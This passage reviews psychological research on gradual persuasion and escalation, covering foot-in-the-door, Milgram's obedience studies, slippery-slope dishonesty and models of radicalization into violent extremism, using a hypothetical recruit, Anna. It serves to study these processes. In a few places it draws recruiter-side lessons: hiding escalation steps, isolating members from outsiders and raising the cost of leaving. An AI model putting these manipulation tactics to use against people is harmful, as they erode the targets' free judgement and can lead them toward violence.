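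Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir found in 1979 that offering to pay people for a small favour can make them less likely to agree to a larger one. They phoned people and asked them to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview. Of those who had taken part unpaid, 64% agreed, compared with 33% of those who had been offered $1.50 and 45% of people who got only the interview request. In a 1975 experiment, Seymour Uranowitz found that having a good reason to do the small favour also reduced later helping. He asked women in supermarkets to guard his bag while he looked for either a lost dollar or a lost wallet. Afterwards 80% of those who had helped over the dollar told another man that he had dropped a parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped over the wallet and 35% of women who had received no request.

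Other results are hard to reconcile with self-perception theory. The theory implies that a more demanding first favour should have a larger effect, but Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found no such relation. In 1995, Gorassini and Olson measured how helpful people thought they were after doing a small favour. On average, people's view of their own helpfulness improved and compliance with a large request rose, but those who now saw themselves as more altruistic were no more likely than others to agree to the large request. It is also odd that one sticker would shape a person's self-image for two weeks, when she agrees to and refuses dozens of other requests in that time.

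Another explanation is that people dislike contradicting themselves. If so, the effect should vanish in people who don't mind doing so. In a 1995 study, Cialdini, Trost and Newsom used a questionnaire to measure people's preference for consistency, and later asked them by phone to complete a 50-item survey. Among those with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after first being asked three short questions about television, and 50% agreed without them. Among the rest, 68% agreed after the short questions and 71% agreed without them.

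Commitment is a more specific explanation. People become attached to a cause they have put effort into, so the effect should be strongest when the large request continues the small one and should fade when the cause changes. The 76% in the sign experiment fits this well, but the 47% for the unrelated petition does not.

Conformity depends on what a request implies about other people. A volunteer collecting signatures gives the impression that most people sign, and the effect should fail if the listener learns that most refused. Reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom, works against the technique and should be strongest when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger tested that case in 1999 and found that people who had just done the requester a small favour agreed to the large one less often than people who had done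 nothing. Burger thinks all these processes can operate at once, and that the balance between them explains why some experiments succeed while others fail or backfire.

Most of these factors make Anna more likely to agree. Nobody pays her, each new act continues the last, and everyone around her has already agreed. Reactance should protect her, since the same people keep asking, but none of the experiments tested whether it lasts through a year of shared dinners.

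### Asking for too much first

Making a large request first and a smaller one second can also work. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. All of them refused, but when then asked about the zoo trip, 50% agreed. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini explained it as reciprocity, in which the requester makes a concession and the listener feels obliged to make one in return. Others attribute it to guilt about refusing.

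Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people on a Cologne campus in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), according to their account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Compliance was about as high as in 1975. People who had refused the extreme request agreed to the zoo trip more often than people who were asked only about the trip or who had first heard a request of similar size.

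The average effect of door-in-the-face is about as small as that of foot-in-the-door. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports an effect of r = 0.14 for agreeing to a request and r = 0.08 for carrying it out. This gap is a reason to be cautious about compliance rates throughout this literature, because many experiments, including Freedman and Fraser's, recorded only whether people agreed.

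Door-in-the-face seems to require the same requester and a short delay. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers first asked some people to answer 50 questions by phone, expecting them to refuse, and a different organisation later asked them to answer 30. These people agreed to the later request less often than people who had heard only that one. Self-perception theory implies this result, since a person who has refused may conclude that she isn't the sort who helps with surveys.

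### How far one message can move an opinion

These experiments all concern requests. The closest idea about opinions comes from *Social Judgment* (1961), where Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland argued that each person has a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions around her own that she finds tolerable. A neutral zone separates this range from her latitude of rejection, the positions she finds objectionable. People tend to see acceptable positions as closer to their own than they are and objectionable ones as further away. An earlier study of Oklahoma's ban on alcohol, by Sherif, Hovland and O. J. Harvey, found that strong supporters of the ban took a mildly critical message to be more hostile than it was. A message should therefore persuade best when it lies near the edge of what the listener will accept, and a message far beyond that edge may push her the other way.

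This gives a mechanism for stepwise persuasion by argument. Imagine a scale from 0 (leave the plant alone) to 10 (burn the manager's house), with Anna at 2. Suppose she will consider a message up to two points beyond her own view, and each such message moves her halfway towards it. A message at 10 has no effect on her because it is too far from her view. Messages that stay two points ahead of her move her one point each, so eight of them take her to 10.

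The result assumes that her latitude of acceptance moves with her and that each small change lasts. If the latitude doesn't move, she never gets past 4. If it does move, but half of her total shift wears off before the next message, she ends up swinging between about 3 and 4 however many messages she hears.

*Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change* (Bochner and Insko, 1966) tested how extreme a single message can be before it becomes less persuasive. Most readers in the experiment believed that people need about eight hours of sleep a night. Each read an essay that recommended between zero and eight hours and was attributed to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA, a community youth and sports centre. Opinions moved furthest at three hours for the essays attributed to the director, and at one hour for those attributed to the physiologist.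 More extreme essays became less persuasive only beyond those points.

So a persuader with one chance to speak did best by asking for a change of five or even seven hours. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people have to move in small steps, at least on a question where few people have taken sides. Moral views about killing are probably much less flexible. And since each person read only one essay, the experiment doesn't show whether several essays asking for smaller changes would have moved them further. The difference between the two sources suggests that trust allows larger steps, which fits the attachment version.

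### Longer chains and worse ends

Almost all of these experiments use one small request followed by the target request. *Disrupt Pique Technique* (Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies, from 1981, 2000 and 2016, in which adding a request in the middle raised compliance more than one small request alone. In the most recent, the target request was to stop smoking for 24 hours. In *Binding communication applied at recycling*, French researchers compared people who did one preparatory act, two easy ones or two more demanding ones. Six weeks later, all three groups reported changing how they sorted their waste, and the change was larger after more acts and after more demanding ones.

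These results suggest that steps can add up, but the chains are only three requests long, compared with Anna's seven rungs. French psychologists tested a longer run of agreement, though its steps didn't get larger. They stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey on food. When the men were asked only this, 30% agreed. After eight questions about odd jobs in the home that nearly everyone answered "no", 60% agreed, and after eight that nearly everyone answered "yes", 83% did.

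A more serious limit is that the target requests were never very objectionable, except in Stanley Milgram's famous shock experiments, which had 30 steps. In the foot-in-the-door studies, the requesters were mostly strangers who wanted something harmless or charitable. Between a sixth and a quarter of Freedman and Fraser's control groups agreed to the target requests outright. Raising agreement from 42% to 58% doesn't show that small steps can raise it from near zero, as they would have to in Anna's case.

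In 2002, Magdalena Paska tested the door-in-the-face technique on harmful causes. She asked drivers outside a supermarket to sign a petition for the removal of parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to collect signatures for the petition. They all refused, and only 12.5% then signed it. Students reacted similarly to a petition against public support for the homeless. A third signed when it was the only request, and none signed after refusing to join a protest. The larger request may have given people time to notice what they were supporting. If so, recruiters for harmful causes have a reason to start small that charities don't. But Paska didn't test starting with a smaller request, so her results don't show whether that would have worked.

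## Experiments on gradual harm and dishonesty

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began at Yale University in August 1961, led volunteers step by step toward an act that almost anyone would refuse if asked at the start. Each volunteer played a teacher who tested another man's memory and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch with each mistake. The labels ran from "slight shock" through "danger: severe shock" to "XXX". The other man, who sat in a separate room, was an actor and received no shocks. When a teacher wavered, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

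Psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1% of people would press every shock switch in Milgram's experiment, according to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*. In the first version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) did so, according to *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017). The actor pretending to be shocked in that version pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped responding after 315. When Milgram had him shout and demand to be let out, 62.5% of participants still pressed every switch.

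### Testing whether the small steps mattered

In 1981 Stephen Gilbert argued that the small increments in Milgram's shock experiments gave the "teachers" no clear place to stop. On this view, Milgram's procedure was a foot-in-the-door technique repeated 29 times. Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, agrees that the increments contributed to obedience, and guesses that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch if it had come first.

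Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing that guess. Modern versions end at the tenth switch, 150 volts, because Burger found a way to estimate the rest of the curve from that point. Within this limit, the Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb asked some volunteers to work up through the ten switches and others to give the 150-volt shock at once. If Gilbert was right, the gradual route should have produced clearly more obedience, but it did not. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, wrote that his interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". Two more studies, in Grzyb and Dolinski's *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), also did not support it.

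These experiments are the most direct laboratory evidence against stepwise persuasion by acts, but their groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, asked 40 volunteers to teach the learner his material before testing him, and 31 of them pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 of 40 who only tested him. That gap of 12.5 percentage points was not statistically significant. It is equivalent to an r of about 0.17, the same as the average foot-in-the-door effect that Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon calculated. Groups of this size would therefore usually fail to detect an effect as large as the one psychologists expect.

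The ten-switch version also leaves little room for small steps to raise obedience, since 85% to 90% of the Polish volunteers in these two studies finished it under the standard procedure. It covers only the first third of the ladder. Most people may be willing to give a stranger one painful shock on request, with or without preparation, and the small steps may matter only for the higher switches, a possibility nobody has tested.

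### Where the refusals came

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) pooled eight of the experiments. In all eight, teachers were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be let out. His growing expressions of pain made no measurable difference. The small increments therefore do not seem to have removed every stopping point, because that should have scattered refusals across the voltage levels or made them more common as the learner's cries grew.

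Gilbert had also noticed the 150-volt point and thought it supported him, because the learner's demand to leave changes the kind of request the teacher faces. From then on, the teacher is hurting someone who has withdrawn consent, whereas before he was punishing a fellow volunteer. Packer reads 150 volts as the point where the teacher decides whether the learner's right to leave outweighs the experimenter's wish to go on, with every later switch confirming that single decision.

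In the version that Burger later copied, 33 of 40 teachers went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33, or 79%, reached the top. On average, nearly 99% of the remaining teachers accepted each of the last 20 switches (0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79). The gradual steps kept most people going while each request resembled the last, but worked much less well at 150 volts, the one point where something new happened. Part of this difference is due to sorting, because the people who would have refused at 200 volts had often already left at 150.

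Several steps on Anna's ladder differ in kind from those before them. Posting the manager's address is the first act aimed at a particular person, and the fire is the first that could kill someone. Milgram's results suggest that she would be most likely to stop at steps like these, and that a recruiter would benefit from making the changes harder to notice.

Burger also stresses that events moved faster in the laboratory than they do in ordinary life. Teachers had to read a question, judge the answer, find the next switch, announce the voltage and press the switch, and the experimenter prompted them whenever they paused. Burger suspects that many more would have stopped if they had been given a few minutes alone after the first protest. Anna has two years, which gives her far more time to reconsider, but also more time to find reasons why the last thing she did was right.

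### What moved obedience up and down

Milgram ran more than 20 variations of his obedience experiment, and the share of participants who obeyed ranged from nearly all to nearly none. The rates below come from Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, Burger, and Grzyb and Doliński.

| Variation | Share who went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher helps | 92.5% |
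| Learner in another room, shouting protests | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse, at 150 and 210 volts | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the strength of each shock | 2.5% |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging the claim about small steps. These teachers had the same 30 switches and the same gentle start, but nobody insisted that they continue, and hardly any of them went far up the scale. The small steps alone had almost no effect. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 conditions with 740 participants, 43.6% of whom went to the end, and coded each condition for features that might matter. According to The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, the most powerful feature was whether the experimenter directed the teacher up the rising levels. That feature combines escalation with instruction, so its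 effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

In the variation with dissenting peers, two actors refused dramatically. In one condition of Burger's replication, a single "teacher" quietly declined to go past 90 volts. In that condition 63% of participants were ready to continue after 150 volts, not significantly fewer than the 70% when nobody refused. Perhaps dissent reduces obedience only when two people refuse, when they make a scene, or when they refuse after the learner has protested. The two experiments differ in all these ways, so they don't show which one matters. Trials of protective methods test some of this more directly.

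Ties to the victim also increased refusal. In *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, an interview with Sankowska-Nazarewicz, Grzyb described a condition in which both volunteers first filled in a questionnaire on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. The experimenter then remarked that their answers matched by 98.4%. About half the teachers then refused, far more than usual in the Polish studies, although the bond had taken only two minutes to create. A group that wants its members to harm outsiders therefore has a reason to keep them from discovering what they have in common with those outsiders.

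Teachers who wanted to stop also had to confront the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis in which an average of 54.6% of teachers finished when quitting required defying the experimenter in person, compared with 11.25% when it did not. Milgram thought teachers dreaded seeming arrogant and rude. If embarrassment in front of a stranger can keep people giving shocks for an hour, the prospect of losing her home and every friend should hold Anna much more firmly. The authority need not be human. Science in Poland reports a version in which a robot gave the orders and 90% of participants followed all of them.

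Who seems to be responsible also influences whether people continue. Burger and colleagues coded what participants said aloud during the replication. Of those who stopped early, 66.7% made at least one remark suggesting that they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2% of those who carried on. It is hard to know whether the feeling or the decision came first, since people who have decided to continue have a motive not to feel responsible.

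### Obedience or agreement

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's teachers complied because they identified with the experimenter and with science and believed they were helping a worthwhile project, rather than because they surrendered to authority. On this reading, the teachers had accepted the experiment's purpose before they touched the first switch, and the escalating shocks mostly showed how far their commitment went.

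Volunteers' responses to the experimenter's prompts give this some support. The first three prompts are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they usually worked. The fourth ("You have no other choice") is a plain order and always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the fourth prompt also broke the experimenter's promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked.

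Experimental tests of the idea have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, ran an online imitation of the procedure and described it as either neuroscience or social science. In two studies people completed more trials for neuroscience, presumably because it seemed more like real science, but a third study did not replicate this. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, presented the laboratory task as a commercial marketing test and found obedience just as high. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since few people identify with a marketing test.

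Whichever side is right, there is little sign that the steps changed what Milgram's teachers believed about hurting people. Many argued with the experimenter and showed severe stress but carried on anyway. Grzyb recalls a woman who had pressed every button and burst into tears when the researchers explained the experiment, because she recognised a lifetime of doing what others told her. In McCauley and Moskalenko's slippery slope, people also come to think the act was right, and a session of under an hour gives little time for that to happen.

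Milgram's 65% compliance figure also needs careful interpretation, because some participants doubted that the shocks were real. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) recounts that historians working in the archives have concluded that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. The figure therefore shows how many people complied in a carefully designed situation. Recruiters also adjust the situation to increase compliance, but unlike Milgram they work with people who can go home.

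### Dishonesty by degrees

Psychologists can study small dishonest acts without these ethical problems, so they have been freer to compare gradual and direct routes to cheating, with conflicting results.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, examined how people react when someone else's conduct gets worse. In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could approve an estimate by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. Each approval earned them 4% of the estimate but had a one in ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents.

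For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates. Across four studies, people who saw the gradual increase were more likely to accept the false estimates, and Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was partly because participants failed to notice the change.

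Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct involving manipulated data, which she denies. The investigation covered four later papers, not the 2009 one, but the 2009 result still deserves little weight until researchers with no connection to Gino replicate it.

A weakness of the design is that participants may honestly have lost track of what $10 in pennies looks like after ten rounds of slowly rising figures. If so, the study shows a drift in judgements of quantity, which is less surprising than a drift in moral standards.

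Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian (2015) studied people's own cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, they gave 73 students three rounds of maths problems and let them check their own answers and pay themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers find out later who had taken too much. One group could earn $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another could earn $2.50 in every round, and a third earned nothing until the last round, when the rate was $2.50. Students on the rising scale cheated at twice the rate of the others. Practice at getting away with it can't be the whole explanation, because the students on a steady $2.50 had just as much practice. The groups were small, though, with only about 24 students in each.

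Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite. In their game, two companies bid for a contract that a public official awarded. Some players could invite the official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of later rounds, and then add the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total. Players were much more likely to pay for the holiday when they could offer it directly than when the banquet came first.

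The result held in all four experiments, including one with real money and one in which every player was a real person. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* reports that players consistently rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one.

The most important difference between these experiments is probably whether refusing an early step ended the sequence. In the penny study and the maths study, the scale rose for everybody, so a student who took nothing extra in the first round still met the $2.50 rate in the third. In the bribery game, players on the gradual route could reach the holiday only by accepting the banquet first. Suppose that half of all players would buy the holiday outright, and that on the gradual route 60% accept the banquet and 75% of those go on to the holiday. The banquet seems to have made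 players much more willing to buy the holiday, from 50% to 75%, but only 45% of those who start on the gradual route buy it. A first step can therefore make people more willing to take the next one and still reduce the number who take it.

The acts also differ in how clearly they are wrong. A padded estimate or a few extra coins is easy to excuse, and one small amount is hard to tell from the next. A banquet and a holiday are two separate bribes, and a player who wants to keep feeling honest has to excuse both. Köbis suggests that people may prefer to get the benefit from a single act, especially when the decisions come in quick succession. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the size of the reward for the first step, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

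Anna is more like a player in the bribery game. She can leave at any rung, at least early on, and from rung 3 onward each act is clearly a new one. Unlike the players, she has months between decisions and a house full of people who help her make excuses.

Dishonesty can also grow without anyone arranging the steps. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot asked people to advise an unseen partner on how much money a jar contained. Advisers' exaggerations grew over the session when exaggerating earned them money, but not when it benefited only the partner. Brain scans of some participants showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to each successive lie, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next lie. The researchers interpreted this as emotional discomfort wearing off.

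This gives the acts version a plausible mechanism, though the lies stayed small and participants set the pace themselves. The study also had no comparison group invited to tell the largest lie first. Ferguson and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to more. Both findings can be true if people get used to repeating the same profitable lie but don't generally go on to other kinds of wrongdoing.

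### The order of moral cases

Participants in these experiments did not have to accept a moral argument. Other research comes closer to step-by-step persuasion by argument, because it tests whether the order in which people consider cases changes what they think is right.

The usual material is a pair of trolley problems. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person. A persuader following Anna's ladder would present the side-track case first, get agreement that one death is better than five, and then present the footbridge case.

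In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of this kind, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts. People who read about pushing first were more likely to treat the two cases alike.

That effect works against a persuader, because the extreme case makes the mild one look worse. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel tested a longer sequence in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (2012). They presented five trolley cases, starting with either the act that people most readily accept or the one they most readily reject. Order changed judgements of the normally accepted acts but had almost no effect on judgements of the normally rejected ones. Agreeing to four milder cases did not lead people to accept the worst one. However,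 the sequence took only minutes, and nobody argued for any position.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of the cases changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that causing a death as a side effect can be acceptable when killing as a means is not. A patient arguer could use this effect, because someone who has adopted a principle may apply it to cases that nobody has mentioned yet.

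*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) found that the order of the cases mattered just as much to participants who were given an enforced delay and encouraged to think about other versions of the case. It also mattered just as much to philosophers who said they were experts on these problems and to those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

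## Life histories of people who joined violent movements

Experiments on moral judgement last minutes and don't involve joining a violent movement, so researchers have mostly studied how people come to plant bombs by working backwards from those who did, using trial records, interviews and memoirs. Many of these life histories describe a gradual path, but it is harder to establish whether the small steps caused the outcome.

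### Stairs and phases

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a narrowing staircase whose floors people must climb in order. People on the ground floor feel unfairly treated. Some climb to the first floor to look for ways to improve their situation, and on the second they grow angry at whoever they blame. On the third floor they come to think terrorism is justified, and on the fourth they join a terrorist group. On the fifth they learn to see enemy civilians as less than human and therefore as legitimate targets.

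Two years later Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, analysts at the New York Police Department, studied about ten jihadist plots in Western countries and described four phases. During "pre-radicalization" the future plotter leads an ordinary life. During "self-identification", often after a crisis such as a lost job or a death in the family, he explores a strict form of Islam and drifts away from his old life. During "indoctrination" he and a small group of like-minded men conclude that the cause requires violence. During "jihadization" the group's members accept fighting as a personal duty and start planning an attack.

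McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) object in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that both models treat the move from approving of violence to taking part in it as just one more step, and do little to explain why so few people take it.

Both models also put belief before action, whereas Anna's ladder mostly puts action first. She joins at rung 2, breaks the law at rung 3 and has no reason to accept killing until rung 7. The staircase is therefore closer to the argument version of the claim, and people who climbed it would not be evidence for the acts version. Some real recruits follow Anna's order, including people in Sageman's examples who adopted the ideology only after joining through friends or relatives. This cannot happen on Moghaddam's staircase.

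### The slippery slope among twelve mechanisms

McCauley and Moskalenko dropped the fixed order. The slippery slope is only one of their twelve mechanisms. Their 2011 book also included the pursuit of risk and status, which is not among the five individual mechanisms they list in 2026. The 2026 version ties the slippery slope to illegal political activity, so under that definition Anna's slope would begin only when she sits down in the road.

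One group mechanism resembles step-by-step persuasion without a persuader. When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, their average opinion usually moves further in that direction, even on questionnaires only the researcher sees. Experiments support two explanations. One is that most of the new arguments people hear in such a discussion favour the side they already prefer. The other is that people admire those somewhat more committed than themselves and don't want to be less committed than average. Anna's housemates could move each other several steps toward an extreme position this way without anyone planning it.

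McCauley and Moskalenko (2011), in *Friction*, illustrate the slippery slope with the Russian revolutionary Adrian Michailov. According to Godfrey (2015), in *Slippery Slope to Terrorism*, a blogger's retelling of the case, Michailov was an orphan who read radical novelists and critics in the library attic of his boarding school and won a scholarship to the University of Moscow. In 1875 he rejected violence and wanted to use his talents to lift peasants out of poverty. Like many students of the time, he went to live among them and spread socialist ideas. The peasants showed little interest, and the police arrested many of the students.

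Michailov then joined the revolutionary organisation Land and Freedom. In July 1878 he drove a carriage in an attempt to free a prisoner whom guards were moving near Kharkov. The attackers shot one of the guards, but the prisoner's horses bolted and the rescue failed. About five weeks later Michailov did almost the same job in St Petersburg, as the driver when Sergei Kravchinsky stabbed the head of the political police, General Nikolai Mezentsov, to death in the street. In three years Michailov had gone from helping peasants to helping an assassin.

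But Michailov had other reasons to become more violent. The government had jailed his friends and put 193 revolutionaries on trial together. Two days before the murder, it had executed another revolutionary, Ivan Kovalsky, and Kravchinsky justified the stabbing as revenge. The case therefore also fits explanations based on political grievance and loyalty to comrades, and one man's story cannot show how much each factor mattered.

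Modern groups often plan a recruit's gradual move toward violence. In *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko draw on interviews with former members to describe a typical sequence in which each task is only slightly riskier than the last. A recruit first carries scraps of information or serves as a lookout. He then delivers a weapon, and later drives a senior member to a meeting. The group trusts him with a gun or a bomb only after he has done these things.

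The groups go slowly because they need to test recruits, and informers and people with doubts often fail. This makes the sequence of tasks hard to interpret, because former members would describe the same sequence even if the tasks changed nobody and only screened out those who would not go through with it.

McCauley and Moskalenko cite one of Milgram's experiments as evidence that the acts themselves change people. In this variation, the experimenter left the room, and a second "teacher", who was an actor, suggested raising the shock with every mistake. Of the volunteers, 20% went up to 450 volts, compared with 2.5% when volunteers chose the shock levels themselves, but someone was again proposing each increase. McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge that Milgram did not measure whether the volunteers' views of the victim changed.

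### Opinion and action as separate pyramids

Their two-pyramids model separates what people think from what they do. Each pyramid has many people at the base and few at the top.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law and targets civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
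| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can move up or down either pyramid and skip levels. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which is about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds. They conclude from figures like these that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

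Some people take part in violence without accepting the ideas behind it. Sophia Perovskaya, a leader of the Russian terrorist group People's Will, at first objected to violence but took part in the group's assassination attempts out of loyalty to her lover, Andrei Zhelyabov. Others accept the ideas long before they act. Humam al-Balawi spent months calling for jihad on the internet but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, which gave him the opportunity to blow himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

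The psychologist Randy Borum argued in 2011 that developing extremist beliefs is a different process from getting involved in violence. Radical belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorism.

### Counting behaviours and months

Jytte Klausen, a political scientist at Brandeis University, tested whether real cases follow the New York phases. In *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2015) examined 68 Americans convicted of terrorism offences inspired by al-Qaeda. They chose 24 observable behaviours, assigned each to a stage and searched court records, online posts and news interviews for the date each first appeared. They then worked backwards from the arrest or attack to the first sign of interest in extremist ideas.

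*A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, 2016) extended this to 135 people. The table lists some of the behaviours, the share of cases in which coders found each one, and how often it appeared at the expected point in those cases.

| Behaviour | Expected stage | Share of the 135 | Appeared as expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeks a new religious authority | Pre-radicalization | 57% | 74% |
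| Voices disillusionment | Pre-radicalization | 42% | 81% |
| Changes dress or habits to show piety | Detachment | 54% | 79% |
| Drops out of school | Detachment | 32% | 49% |
| Joins a circle of extremist peers | Peer immersion | 69% | 97% |
| Says they want to fight or attack | Peer immersion | 85% | 97% |
| Takes practical steps toward violence | Action | 64% | 100% |

No behaviour appeared in every biography, but the order was more regular than critics of stage models might expect. Joining a circle of extremist peers nearly always came before talk of wanting to act, which fits the attachment version. Some of the agreement with the model comes from the method. The timelines end at arrest or attack, and a man who buys bomb parts usually reaches one or the other soon afterwards, so the purchase could hardly appear early. Klausen also moved some behaviours between stages after a pilot study,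 which would improve the fit.

The median time from first interest to arrest or attack was 50 months. A quarter of the offenders took more than seven years, while the fastest quarter typically took one to two years. Everyone who took four to six months had been drawn in by close friends or family.

A path to violence can take four years, but its length doesn't show how many steps it took to change the person's mind. Klausen found that the slowest offenders typically spent years looking for a chance to fight. Elton Simpson, who attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Texas in 2015, had been considering violence for close to a decade and had tried to join a group in Somalia.

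Klausen also reports that the process sped up, from a median of 64 months for people who began before 2010 to 18.5 months for those who began later. She attributes this to social media and the Islamic State's willingness to accept almost anyone. But at least part of the acceleration comes from the cut-off date, because the later group could include only people who moved fairly quickly. Someone who first became interested in 2012 and took six years to act could not appear in a report from 2016.

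Najibullah Zazi's case shows how a final step can come from someone else. Zazi sold coffee in Manhattan's financial district from a cart with a "God Bless America" sign. In September 2006 a friend gave him recorded sermons by extremist preachers, and he and two former schoolmates began listening to them. By early 2008 he was growing a beard and dressing differently. That April the three vowed to fight in Afghanistan, and in August they flew to Pakistan and walked around Peshawar asking for someone to take them to a Taliban camp. A recruiter sent them to al-Qaeda, whose planners trained them for an attack in the United States instead. A year later Zazi drove to New York as part of a plot to bomb the subway.

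Zazi set out to join a war and then agreed to something else, much as stepwise persuasion predicts. But he was already willing to kill when he boarded the plane, so al-Qaeda only had to change the target. In another case, the FBI supplied the last step. Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a student in Oregon, wanted to fight abroad until he found he was on the no-fly list. He then met undercover agents, chose a Christmas tree lighting ceremony as his target and tried to set off a fake truck bomb that the FBI had planted. This has to count as his endpoint in Klausen's timeline, though nobody knows where he would have stopped on his own.

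START's *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)* (2023), a larger dataset from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers about 3,200 extremist offenders of every ideology from 1948 to 2021. It classifies about 60% of them as violent, meaning that they intended to hurt or kill people. Offenders who were older, married, better educated or in steady work were less likely to be violent. Those with earlier criminal records, signs of mental illness or a habit of acting alone were more likely to be. Earlier work on the same data, summarised in START's *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)*, found no single pathway to violent extremism.

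These patterns show that people who became violent often differed from other extremists beforehand. They provide little evidence about radicalization through small steps, because PIRUS compares offenders with one another and is mainly useful for describing what kinds of people they were. Its records also end before extremists could discuss their plans with a modern chatbot.

### Puzzle pieces and burned bridges

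Hafez and Mullins (2015), in *The Radicalization Puzzle*, reject the word "process" because it suggests an orderly sequence that they could not find in the research on Muslims in the West. They propose four factors that can combine differently in each case: grievances, networks of friends and relatives, ideology, and supporting settings such as training camps or online forums. They describe the role of social ties as one of the most reliable findings and cite Scott Kleinmann's study of 83 violent Islamists in the United States, in which such ties were key to 77 of them adopting the ideology.

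McCauley and Moskalenko counter with a 2006 passage by the psychologists Max Taylor and John Horgan, who use "process" to mean that actions are tied to other actions and reactions, not necessarily in a neat sequence. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Hafez and Mullins still accept that people rarely go from inaction to violence without a series of commitments. They doubt only that the commitments come in a standard order, which stepwise persuasion doesn't require.

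Leaders encourage recruits to make early commitments that are hard to undo, such as breaking the law, going to a training camp or recording a video that announces a suicide attack. Each raises the exit cost, which is what a member would lose by leaving. A recruit who leaves may face prison, reprisals from the group or the loss of every friend he has.

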